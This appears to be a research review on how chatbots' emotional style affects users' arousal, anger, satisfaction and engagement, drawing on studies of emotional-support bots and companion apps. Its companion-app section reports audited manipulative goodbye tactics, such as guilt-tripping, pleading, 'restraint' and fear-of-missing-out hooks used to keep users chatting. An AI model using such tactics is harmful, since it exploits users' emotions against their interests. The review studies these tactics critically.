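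Researchers can track changes in users' arousal by asking them to rate it repeatedly. *Modeling user context for valence prediction from narratives* (2019) describes a dataset in which 100 people told two unhappy and two happy five-minute stories from their lives, and rated how sleepy or excited they felt before and after each one. A chatbot study could ask for such ratings between turns. But the questions interrupt the conversation and draw attention to the feeling. Users may also guess what the researchers hope to find, and two people may mean different things by the same rating.

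An assistant could also infer arousal from what users write, without asking them. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to do this for a competition, using texts by American service workers who had also rated their own feelings. The system had the best arousal results of 25 teams, with a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.67 for valence. Its success with arousal came largely from people whose earlier texts and ratings it already had, which an assistant would lack for a new user.

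The same competition also tested how well programs could forecast the next change in a person's arousal. A simple formula that used only the person's current rating reached a correlation of 0.67, and adding the text reduced it to 0.41. The current rating probably predicts the change because unusually high or low ratings tend to drift back towards the middle, an effect called regression to the mean. People who open a chatbot when they are furious will often be calmer ten minutes later whatever reply they get, so a study needs a comparison group.

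### Sensors and voices

Bodily signals avoid some of these problems because people can't easily adjust them to please a researcher. They respond to much else besides emotion.

| Measure | What it captures | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | Sweating, which increases with bodily arousal | Heat, movement, a loose sensor |
| Heart rate | How fast the heart beats | Exercise, coffee, posture |
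| Pupil size | Widening of the pupils | Screen brightness, mental effort |
| Voice | Pitch, loudness and pace of speech | Background noise, natural differences between speakers, deliberate control |

None of the first three measures can distinguish delight from terror, since both may quicken the pulse. The measures also often don't match one another. In *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space*, pupil size and skin conductance each tracked how aroused people said they were, but neither predicted the other from one trial to the next. *Arousal Effects on Pupil Size, Heart Rate, and Skin Conductance* found a typical correlation of only 0.07 between people's pupil and heart-rate responses to pictures of faces. A researcher who recorded several signals and reported only the one that changed could therefore make almost any chatbot appear calming.

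A feeling may also not register on physiological sensors. *Reflecting on Existential Threats Elicits Self-Reported Negative Affect but No Physiological Arousal* found that people reported feeling worse but showed no physiological arousal. Negative affect is mainly a matter of valence, so an upset reader won't necessarily have a faster heart rate.

Pupil size is also harder to interpret with voice assistants. *Pupil dilation reflects the authenticity of received nonverbal vocalizations* found that listeners' pupils responded to how genuine an emotional sound was, and that the effect depended on the emotion. An artificial voice might therefore change pupil size just because of how genuine it sounds.

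The user's voice is easy to record in a spoken conversation, and it contains information that a transcript lacks. But it shows only the arousal the user expresses, and someone may speak evenly while seething. Self-report is the better main measure of how a reply affected its reader, with sensors as a check on whether the body changed as well.

### What PAIR got wrong about its users

*PAIR* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed comparison of a chatbot's estimates with its users' own reports. The chatbot, also called PAIR, is an emotional-support assistant with a voice and an animated face. Nineteen American adults aged 18 to 33, none in psychological or psychiatric treatment, used it for 14 days and completed 1,093 sessions. Half the sessions lasted less than about three minutes.

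In each session, the participant described an event and rated their own valence, arousal and dominance on nine-point SAM scales. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the same three ratings from the description. PAIR then asked questions, acknowledged the feeling and suggested steps such as taking a break or looking at the event differently. Afterwards the participant gave new ratings, and the model made new estimates from the transcript. Participants never saw the estimates, so they couldn't be influenced by them.

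| | Correlation with self-report | Average size of error | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence, before guidance | 0.68 | 1.20 | +0.21 |
| Valence, after guidance | 0.61 | 1.12 | −0.13 |
| Arousal, before guidance | 0.24 | 1.65 | −0.13 |
| Arousal, after guidance | 0.18 | 1.96 | −1.10 |

Reducing the arousal scale to "low" and "high" barely helped. The model's initial estimate was right in 62% of sessions, compared with 55% expected by chance. The NRC word list did even worse, as its arousal scores had a correlation of 0.02 with the participants' own.

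The signed error is the most important figure for anyone building a calming assistant, but its meaning depends on which end of the scale is calm, and researchers have used both. The rating instructions in *Machine individuality* (2026) run from 1 for excited to 9 for calm, while *Emosaic* (2020) notes that the makers of a widely used word list reversed its ratings afterwards so that 9 meant excited. In PAIR, high numbers mean high arousal, as shown by Quan and colleagues' report that arousal fell by 0.55 in sessions that began with anxiety and rose by 0.78 in those that began with dejection. They define the error as the estimate minus the self-report, so an error of −1.10 means that the model rated users more than a point calmer than they rated themselves.

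The model also got the direction of the average change wrong, estimating that people had become calmer when they reported being slightly more activated. Participants' self-reported arousal rose by 0.33 during a session. Over the same period, the model's error moved from −0.129 to −1.097, a shift of −0.968, so its estimates must have fallen by about 0.63 (0.334 − 0.968 = −0.634). Possibly the transcript contained soothing advice and the model treated it as evidence that people had calmed down. If developers had used these estimates to grade PAIR, they would have concluded that it calmed its users, contrary to what the users reported on average.

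The rise in arousal was not necessarily bad, since more energy would raise a SAM arousal score just as more tension would. Valence also rose by 0.53 on average, and one participant described starting out drained and leaving in a better state. The study did not establish that PAIR caused any of the changes, because it had no comparison group and both anxious and dejected people would tend to move back towards the middle even without PAIR.

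The model's difficulty with arousal may come largely from working only with text. Participants typed four-fifths of their descriptions, and PAIR transcribed the spoken ones before the model made its estimates, which removed pitch and pace. Eight participants said the model had misjudged how strongly they felt. One said it took her emotions "way too extreme", and another distinguished venting from being angry. Participants' sense of being understood averaged 5.45 out of 7, but it had little to do with how accurate the estimates were, so a user's satisfaction is not evidence that an assistant has correctly estimated how agitated they are.

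### A test that isolates arousal

A sound experiment would give people the same advice at two levels of expressed arousal. For instance, the user with the resignation email would get the same three steps either with capitals, urgent verbs and exclamation marks or without them.

Independent raters should confirm, before users see the replies, that the versions differ in expressed arousal but match in content, valence, warmth and agreement with the user. Removing exclamation marks may make a reply seem colder, so the writers may need to add a friendly phrase and test it again. With few raters, a statistical test could miss a large difference in warmth, so a non-significant result isn't enough to show that the versions match. The researchers should set the largest acceptable difference in advance, such as 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and require the whole 95% confidence interval to fall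 within that limit in either direction.

The researchers would then randomly assign users to the agitated version, the calm version or a short wait before their reply. All users would rate their arousal at the start and again a few minutes later. The two groups that received a reply straight away would also rate their arousal the next day. The results below are invented and assume 350 people in each group, with 9 meaning most aroused.

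| Group | Before | Right after | Change | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agitated wording | 6.4 | 6.1 | −0.3 | 4.4 |
| Calm wording | 6.4 | 5.2 | −1.2 | 4.3 |
| Waiting | 6.4 | 5.8 | −0.6 | not compared |

Arousal fell by 0.3 points in people who read the agitated reply and by 0.6 in people who only waited, so the agitated wording kept arousal 0.3 points higher than it would otherwise have been. Without the other groups, a developer could claim that the agitated reply calmed people. The calm wording lowered arousal by 0.6 points more than waiting did. If individual changes vary as much as they did in PAIR, where their standard deviation was 1.39, each of these differences has a margin of error of about 0.21. All three groups differ reliably right after the reply, but by the next day the two wordings no longer differ by more than the margin of error. The difference in wording would still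 matter if more people in the agitated group had sent the email that evening, so the study should also record what users did.

A smaller study could easily miss such effects. With as much variation as in PAIR, a study needs about 340 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points, and about 85 per group for a difference of 0.6.

Measuring escalation requires ratings over several turns. The simplest summary is the slope b in A(t) = A(0) + bt, where A(t) is felt arousal after turn t. In an invented example, average ratings over four turns rise from 5.0 to 5.3, 5.7, 6.0 and 6.4 in the agitated group and fall from 5.0 to 4.9, 4.8, 4.6 and 4.5 in the calm group. The best-fitting slopes are +0.35 and −0.13 points per turn. The first would be evidence of escalation if its margin of error excluded zero, and the difference of 0.48 between the groups would estimate the effect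 of the wording.

Long conversations make the test harder to run. Writers can't prepare every reply in advance, so one model could draft the advice and another reword it at the assigned arousal level, with raters checking a sample of the transcripts. Rating every turn would tire users, so researchers could ask each user for a rating at a few randomly chosen turns. They also need to follow up with people who leave early. If calmer users leave and angry ones stay, the average arousal of those who remain will rise even though nobody has become more agitated.

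Scoring the arousal expressed in each chatbot reply, as well as the arousal the user feels, would show which rises first. Simulated conversations can provide only the reply scores. In Spiral-Bench, for example, a language model plays the user, so there is no human reader whose arousal could change.

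## Do different chatbot styles change how people feel and behave?

Experiments with human readers have found that a chatbot's style affects their anger, trust and satisfaction. Researchers have seldom asked readers how emotionally aroused they feel, and a study in which they asked 360 people found no clear difference between styles.

### Less anger, more boredom

In *Polite But Boring*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) tested three ways of telling people that they are about to make a poor choice. They asked 158 American adults to imagine wanting something that went against advice they had accepted, such as fast food despite high blood pressure, or a flight despite a plan to cut emissions. OpenAI's GPT-4o then corrected them in one or two sentences. In the direct version, it gave an order ("You should not buy a new larger television"). In the polite version, it made a suggestion and acknowledged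 that the choice was the person's own. In the third version, which Cox and colleagues call verbal leakage, it hesitated and seemed to let a blunter opinion slip before correcting itself.

Each participant saw one style in two scenarios and rated the message on scales from 1 to 7. They also described how it affected their plans, and a researcher who didn't know which style they had seen sorted those answers.

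| | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Attention and thought | 3.28 | 3.39 | 3.48 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Answers that described a change of plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |

Politeness reduced anger and the sense of being pushed around, and it was the most persuasive style. All the anger scores were low, so the direct chatbot caused irritation rather than rage. Its messages also had low expressed arousal, with no capitals, exclamation marks or urgent words. People seem to have disliked taking orders from it, and one participant wanted to stay up watching television "just to spite the algorithm". The lack of explanations may have made this worse, because the researchers told the direct version that it didn't need to give reasons but didn't tell the other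 two this.

The evidence of boredom comes only from participants' comments, since nobody rated their boredom or arousal. Some called the polite chatbot kind, supportive or calm, while others found it "bland", "monotone" or "generic". Cox and colleagues warn that a safe style may replace anger, a high-arousal state, with boredom, a low-arousal one, and that bored users may leave. Participants' ratings show no immediate drop in engagement, since the polite messages got about as much attention and thought as the others. But people saw only one message per scenario, and a bland chatbot could become tiresome after a month.

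Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, measured felt arousal. They had 360 adults in the European Union and the United Kingdom chat for three minutes with a version of GPT-4o that was raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. The eight versions combined an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive manner, and emotional or rational appeals. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate, and rated their valence, arousal and dominance with the Self-Assessment Manikin.

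Pessimistic agents lowered people's valence by 1.85 points on the nine-point scale. Felt arousal did not differ significantly between the eight agents. Similarly, in the study of virtual humans, people recognised the virtual humans' arousal but did not feel it themselves.

The result doesn't rule out an effect of style on arousal. The optimistic agents had instructions to use words such as "excited" and the pessimistic ones words such as "worried", so both sides of that comparison contained high-arousal language. The comparison between emotional and rational appeals is closer to a test of expressed arousal, because the emotional agents were supposed to convey raw grief or joy. It had 181 people in one group and 179 in the other, which gives about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. A smaller effect could easily have gone undetected, especially since nobody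 rated their arousal before the chat. A charity appeal is also a milder test than a conversation about the user's own crisis.

The eight agents did not raise significantly different amounts of money. Pessimistic agents collected slightly more than optimistic ones, a borderline significant difference, even though people found them less trustworthy and less competent. Across all the agents, each extra point on the arousal scale was associated with €0.29 more in donations, and each extra point of valence with €0.52 more. Genç and colleagues treat a higher arousal score as more arousal, but their question ran from 1 for high energy to 9 for low energy. Unless they reversed the scores, calmer people gave more. The scoring does not affect the comparison of donations between agents.

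### Friendlier chatbots, happier users

Friendliness has a clearer effect, at least on satisfaction. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) asked 470 Americans to imagine arriving in an unfamiliar capital without their phone or documents, and gave them eight minutes to find their embassy on a map. A friendly chatbot guided 155 of them, and a direct one guided 157 along the same route. The other 158 had written step-by-step instructions instead of a chatbot.

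People who used the friendly chatbot rated their satisfaction with the conversation at 101.9 on a scale from 19 to 133, compared with 95.9 for the direct one. The difference is a little over a third of a standard deviation. Users of the friendly chatbot also found the embassy more often (76% against 62%), but people with written instructions did best.

Derner and colleagues did not measure arousal, so their study can't show whether the friendly chatbot helped people under time pressure think by calming them. The chatbot also repeated instructions when people seemed confused and mentioned nearby landmarks, either of which could help someone read a map. People succeeded with written instructions that offered no encouragement, too, which suggests they didn't need soothing to do the task.

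The same experiment provides some evidence on whether a chatbot's style spreads to its users. Derner and colleagues compared the users' messages with the chatbot's in length, style and use of positive words. The messages matched only to a limited extent, in some features but not others. People therefore seem to copy a chatbot much less in a short, practical text exchange than they copy each other in the face-to-face contact that *Emotional Contagion* describes, although users can feel something without writing differently.

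Adolescents also prefer a friendlier manner. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed two transcripts to 284 American parents and their children aged 11 to 15. In both, a chatbot helped a student whose ideas for a group project had been ignored by classmates. The "relational" chatbot said it cared and would always be there to listen. The "transparent" one mentioned that AI has no feelings and gave advice in more general terms.

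About one adolescent in ten wanted neither chatbot. Of those who chose one or liked both equally, 67% preferred the relational chatbot and 14% the transparent one. Parents favored the relational chatbot less strongly, at 53% to 29%. The adolescents felt closer to the relational chatbot (3.62 against 2.83 on a five-point scale) and trusted it more (3.95 against 3.64). Kim and colleagues' conclusion that adolescents found the two equally helpful looks doubtful. The difference was not statistically significant in their model, but the averages were 4.29 and 3.88, a wider gap than the one for trust.

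Adolescents who preferred the relational style were more anxious than those who preferred the transparent one, with scores of 51.3 and 44.9 on a scale where 50 is average and the standard deviation is 10. They also reported more stress. The questions were about their lives in general, so the scores don't show that the relational transcript made anyone anxious. But they suggest that a developer who matches the style to users' preferences may give the warmer chatbot to the more distressed users.

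The relational transcript is livelier as well as warmer. Its chatbot exclaims "Oh no, that must've really hurt!" and calls the student "super brave", whereas the transparent chatbot uses no exclamation marks. The student is also more worked up in the relational transcript, describing the day as "awful" rather than as not good. The adolescents may therefore have preferred this transcript for its warmth, its energy or its promise of company, or because they found its student more like themselves. Kim and colleagues did not ask the adolescents how emotionally aroused they felt after reading.

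### Four weeks with a neutral or engaging voice

Learning how a chatbot's style affects people who use it every day takes a longer study than a single message or short chat. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 people for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants had to use it for at least five minutes a day, according to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*, and exchanged more than 300,000 messages.

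The trial measured loneliness, social contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of these. People assigned the engaging voice were not detectably more or less lonely or dependent than those assigned the neutral one. With about 327 people in each mode, a simple comparison could have missed an effect smaller than roughly a fifth of a standard deviation.

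The trial's main finding about dependence was that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they used. This is a correlation, so heavy use may make people dependent, or people who are already lonely may spend longer talking to a chatbot.

OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), is more favorable to voice. It reports that people with voice models had better emotional well-being once the analysis adjusted for how long they used them. That adjustment can mislead, because the researchers assigned the voice at random but not the time spent, and the voice may itself affect how long people stay. Comparing only people who spent equal time could then mean comparing different kinds of people. The unadjusted result, which shows no significant effect, is more useful to a company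 choosing a default voice.

The trial is good evidence against large effects on loneliness and dependence over four weeks, but arousal was not one of its four outcomes. An engaging voice might excite someone for ten minutes every evening without changing how lonely they are at the end of the month, or it might excite them no more than the neutral voice does.

Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary use of ChatGPT. They ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations and collected 4,076 survey responses. They compared "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day, with a random sample of that mode's users. The classifiers flag signs of states such as loneliness, dependence and affection, which can occur at any level of arousal.

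Most of the sampled conversations were fairly neutral or practical, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. Power users were slightly more likely than other users to regard ChatGPT as a friend, though only a minority of either group did. They were also slightly more upset when its voice or personality changed.

In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations, most emotional signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. These signs were slightly more common in the older Standard Voice Mode, which read out a text model's replies, than in Advanced Voice Mode, which produced speech directly. If expressive speech were the main reason for emotional conversations, the newer mode should have had more such conversations. But users chose the mode themselves, and Phang and colleagues suggest they may not have got used to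 the newer one yet.

### Arousal mixed up with warmth

Kirk and colleagues' *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) uses the most precise method of changing a chatbot's manner. The method relies on a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity while it writes. They trained one for relationship-seeking behaviour and applied it to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. Adding the full vector made the model warm and sociable, while subtracting it made it cold and formal. Intermediate strengths brought the total to five versions.

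In a calibration study with 297 people, relationship-seeking rose linearly with the strength of the vector, and the replies stayed coherent. Kirk and colleagues then used the five versions in randomised trials to separate the effect of the vector's strength from that of repeated exposure. Most other experiments compare two or three styles, so they can't show whether a little of a style has a different effect from a lot.

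| Study | Participants | Main result | Why it doesn't isolate arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues | 158 adults | Politeness reduced anger and perceived threat, but some people found it dull | Orders threaten people's freedom as well as sounding different |
| Genç and colleagues | 360 adults | Pessimism lowered valence; felt arousal did not differ significantly | The agents differed in attitude, authority and type of appeal |
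| Derner and colleagues | 470 adults | The friendly chatbot beat the direct one on satisfaction and success | The friendly chatbot was warmer and gave extra help |
| Kim and colleagues | 284 adolescents and their parents | Adolescents felt closer to the relational chatbot and trusted it more | Warmth, claims of feeling and the student's own words also changed |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people, for four weeks | The assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, social contact, dependence or problematic use | It compared whole modes of use, and arousal was not an outcome |
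| Kirk and colleagues | 297 people in the calibration study | Relationship-seeking rose steadily with the dose | The vector changed warmth, sociability and formality together |

None of these experiments separates arousal from warmth. The friendly versions tend to be livelier, and the quiet versions tend to be cold, formal or bossy. So if people prefer the friendly version, we learn little about how they would react to a warm, quiet reply.

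A steering vector could help fill the gap. Researchers could train one on pairs of replies that are equally warm but differ in expressed arousal. They could then run a calibration study to check that readers notice more arousal, but no change in warmth, as the vector's strength increases.

They would also need a suitable scale for reporting felt arousal. *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a chatbot for stress management, labelled the ends of its arousal scale "calm" and "tense" instead of the usual "calm" and "excited". This is close to Thayer's scale of tension and suits a chatbot that aims to relieve stress. It is less suitable for general-purpose assistants because it could miss or misrecord happy excitement.

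### Does a calm default have to be boring?

Calm and boredom are both low in arousal, but calm is pleasant and boredom is unpleasant. A developer who measured only arousal could not tell whether a user had settled down or lost interest. Any test of a calmer default therefore has to measure valence too, and should record whether people come back.

The complaints about the polite chatbot in Cox and colleagues' experiment were often about its content. Participants said that it seemed to follow a script, told them what they wanted to hear or was too soft. One had expected it to be frank about how bad screens are before bed. A reply can avoid these faults and stay calm. For someone with high blood pressure who is about to order a burger, "Have you considered something lighter?" is polite and forgettable. "The burger is most of your salt for the day. The rice bowl has much less, and you'd still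 get a hot meal" is just as calm, but gives a reason and a specific suggestion. If participants were bored because the polite chatbot was vague, the second reply should be less dull, but the experiment didn't compare vague and specific polite replies.

The harm a dull chatbot does also depends on what people are using it for. If the user with the resignation email finds the reply dull but leaves the email in drafts, little is lost. Ordering them not to send it could provoke them into sending it. Dullness matters more for someone trying to change their diet over six months, because the advice can't help once they stop opening the app.

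Cox and colleagues recommend offering more than one style, such as by asking new users whether they want a coach or an assistant. People may accept bluntness more readily if they asked for it. For everyone else, the experiments support a default style of suggesting and explaining instead of giving orders. Researchers have not yet tested whether expressing less arousal in such replies would make people calmer.

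Making a chatbot more entertaining also has risks. Some participants found the version with hesitations and slips funny, human and willing to hold them to account. Others thought it rude, and one said they felt so ashamed that they probably wouldn't eat. On average it made people about as angry as the direct orders did, and it was less persuasive than the polite version that people had called bland.

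## What have companion apps shown about keeping users emotionally stirred?

Companion apps such as Replika, Character.ai and Chai offer an ongoing friendship or romance with a chatbot. They earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so they lose revenue when users get bored. If stirring people up is a good way to keep them talking, these apps are a likely place to see it happen. Researchers have studied anger, curiosity, grief and loneliness among the apps' users, but the main studies did not measure how emotionally aroused users felt.

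### How the apps respond to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) looks at the moment when a user tries to leave. In three sets of chatbot conversations, 12% to 23% contained a farewell such as "gtg" or "ttyl", and farewells were more common in longer ones. A farewell gives the app a chance to respond before the user has gone.

They then audited six apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot, and announced that it was leaving. The researchers repeated this 200 times per app and sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics:

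- **Premature exit** (34% of manipulative replies): the chatbot suggests that the user is leaving too soon.
- **Emotional neglect** (21%): it implies that leaving will hurt it.
- **Pressure to respond** (20%): it demands an answer or an explanation.
- **Fear of missing out** (16%): it hints at something the user will miss.
- **Restraint** (13%): it acts out stopping the user, for example by grabbing their arm.
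- **Ignoring the goodbye** (3%): it carries on as if the user had said nothing.

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. The apps differed widely in how often they used any of these tactics.

| App | Manipulative replies | Shows adverts | Sells paid extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes |
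| Character.ai | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Including it brings the figure for all six apps to 31%. The audit used short chats with a simulated user, so it can't show how often real users encounter these tactics after months with the same companion.

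Some of the pressure to keep using a companion app comes from the app itself. According to Neuroscience News, Character.ai warned people who were deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love we shared".

### Staying without enjoying it

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion they built on GPT-4. Participants then had to say goodbye. Jessie answered with one of six messages, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these messages and rated how much they would want to stop using the app.

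| Jessie's reply | Extra time | Extra messages | Wish to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye: "I hope you have a calm and peaceful day" | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Emotional neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |
| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Pressure to respond: "You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
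| Restraint: "No, you're not going" | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Fear of missing out: "I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |

(For the last column, the plain goodbye was "Okay. That's all for now".)

All five manipulative messages kept people chatting longer than the plain goodbye. The 14-fold increase the paper claims comes from the fear-of-missing-out message and sounds dramatic partly because so few people replied to the plain goodbye. The actual gain was about three messages and 82 seconds.

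The most effective message was one of the calmest in tone, with no exclamation mark or plea. The begging message held people for less than half as long. A message therefore didn't need to express high arousal to keep people in the conversation. But the experiment doesn't isolate arousal, because the messages also differed in what they promised, and "one more thing" almost requires the other person to ask what it is.

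Participants also rated how angry, curious and guilty the reply had made them, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. The researchers used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a message's effect comes from changing a particular feeling. It multiplies the change in that feeling by the extra chat associated with each additional point on its rating scale.

Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words after every manipulative reply, but not why they stayed longer. Angry participants seem to have sent a retort, such as "Are you threatening me?", and left. Curiosity helped explain the increases in messages, words and time after the fear-of-missing-out message. Guilt and expected enjoyment explained none of the increase.

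A third experiment, with 1,160 people, compared only that message with the plain goodbye. Expected enjoyment was about 57 out of 100 with either reply, but after a 15-minute chat, curiosity was 68 with the message and 52 with the goodbye. The effect was just as large after a five-minute chat, so it did not depend on a long acquaintance.

This is the best evidence that a chatbot can hold someone's attention without offering more pleasure. It is weaker evidence that arousal is what keeps them engaged, because the most effective tactic worked partly through curiosity, and people can be curious while calm.

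Even curiosity explains little of the effect. It rose by 15.3 points after the longer chat, and each point went with about 0.4 seconds of extra conversation, or roughly six seconds in total. The same message had added 82 seconds in the earlier experiment. Politeness may account for some of the rest. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had answered a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and 43% of people answered politely.

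The study's design gives two more reasons for caution. Participants rated their feelings after the extra conversation had ended, so some of the anger that supposedly prolonged the conversation could have come from arguing with Jessie during that time. They were also paid volunteers who said goodbye because the researchers told them to. People who need to sleep or collect a child may be less likely to keep chatting.

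Begging and restraint made people want to quit, so a company that listened to complaints would have a reason to drop those tactics. It would not have the same reason to drop the fear-of-missing-out message, which did not have this effect even though people recognised it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye.

### Mirroring in shared conversations

A chatbot could also keep people stirred by matching their emotions during the conversation. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) collected more than 30,000 screenshots of companion chats posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. A classifier scored each message for joy, love, optimism, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. These are separate categories, so the study did not measure valence or arousal on a scale.

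The chatbots mirrored their users' emotions. When a user's message scored 0.10 higher for joy, the reply scored about 0.033 higher. The equivalent increase was 0.017 for sadness, 0.011 for anger and 0.009 for fear. The link was stronger for all three pleasant emotions than for any of the unpleasant ones. If arousal were driving the mirroring, the link should have been stronger for anger and fear than for sadness.

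Chu and colleagues' figures suggest that the chatbots mirrored users' emotions more weakly, although the researchers describe this as amplification. They compared the chatbot's reply to a user's first strongly emotional message with the chatbot's own average, which shows that it reacted but not that it became more emotional than the user. Overall, the chatbots expressed less anger than the users did.

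Some chatbot replies escalated. When one user swore at a chatbot, it described itself screaming in rage and answered in capitals. Chatbots also played along with most sexual or violent provocations, though playing along doesn't necessarily escalate them.

For seven of the eight emotions, the user was usually the first to express the emotion strongly. The screenshots are therefore better evidence that chatbots follow users' emotions than that they provoke them. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to post the funny or shocking parts of a conversation. Screenshots also don't show how the user felt afterwards.

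### Grief when a companion changes

In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. Chatbots that had flirted with their users began to reply "let's change the subject". De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from that January and February in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). Users wrote about as many positive posts as negative ones before the update, but 141 negative and 60 positive posts a day after it.

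Sadness was the most common emotion after the update, but not reliably more common than anger, fear or surprise, so the reaction mixed high- and low-arousal emotions. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts.

In a survey for the same paper, 120 Replika users rated how much they would mourn various losses on a 100-point scale. Losing Replika averaged 64, below losing a pet at 75 but above losing a favourite brand at 47. The researchers then asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Expected mourning was 51 among those who imagined that their companion had turned cold, compared with 8 among those whose companion stayed the same. An option to go back to the old version lowered the rating for a cold companion to 39. But when nothing had changed, the same option raised it from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect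 a hidden change.

An upgrade can also upset users. In another experiment, users imagined that their companion had become able to talk to thousands of people and love hundreds of them at once. Most agreed that this was a technical improvement, but their expected mourning was 40, compared with 14 when the companion hadn't changed.

Boles (2026), in the Harvard Gazette article *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes a 2026 follow-up in which De Freitas's team analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and a general assistant, ChatGPT. The team compared the 30 days before and after Replika's 2023 update and OpenAI's August 2025 launch of GPT-5, which reportedly made ChatGPT colder. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned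 mental health.

The team classified each post's valence and main emotion, but not its arousal. De Freitas told the Gazette that the wording of posts is no substitute for a clinical assessment, and that Reddit users are probably more invested than most. Selection bias is an even greater concern with posts from a protest campaign. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes an analysis of 1,482 posts by people who wanted OpenAI to restore GPT-4o, the model that GPT-5 replaced, and who wrote about it as if a friend had died.

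These users were grieving for lost intimacy and warmth, and nothing in the results suggests they missed being agitated. But a developer who made an assistant calmer could provoke the same reaction if the assistant also became colder, and letting users return to the earlier version would only partly help.

### Comfort, loneliness and attachment

Companions also comfort people. De Freitas has published experimental evidence that they reduce loneliness, an effect he and his co-authors attribute to users feeling heard. *Do AI companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), a digest from the app maker Veisund, reports that a short session helped about as much as talking to another person.

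Studies of longer use are less encouraging. Moen also describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which heavier use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness, and lonelier people turned to chatbots more, so each may reinforce the other. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that Replika users' posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) describes a Stanford-led study in which the people who confided most in companions had the lowest well-being, though this may be because unhappy people have more to confide.

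Excitement and calm could each relieve loneliness, so heavy use of a companion app could reflect either. In psychology, an attachment figure is someone a person wants to stay close to, turns to when distressed, relies on as a base for exploring the world, and misses when apart. Comforting a distressed person is a form of calming, and a user who opens Replika every night may be looking for that.

Researchers disagree about whether such bonds count as attachment. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached*, describes a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* that judged 12 studies of robots and chatbots against strict definitions. The reviewers, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, concluded that the evidence does not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. In one of the studies, a survey of student Replika users,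 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high support from the chatbot, but feeling supported falls well short of meeting all four criteria for attachment.

The review doesn't rule out attachment. The researchers had lost the records of their original search, and they describe their set of studies as incomplete. De Freitas still speaks of attachment to AI, and he told the Gazette that it is not a problem in itself.

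Researchers disagree more sharply about addiction. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, question the idea of "ChatGPT addiction". In UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), Dongwook Yoon, senior author on a study of people who described themselves online as hooked, calls chatbot addiction a growing problem that some researchers deny. Some of those users felt anxious or upset when they tried to quit. Yan's wider review, *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (2026), rated 16 of 22 empirical studies of dependence and related problems as weaker evidence and the other six as moderate.

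### How far this applies to general assistants

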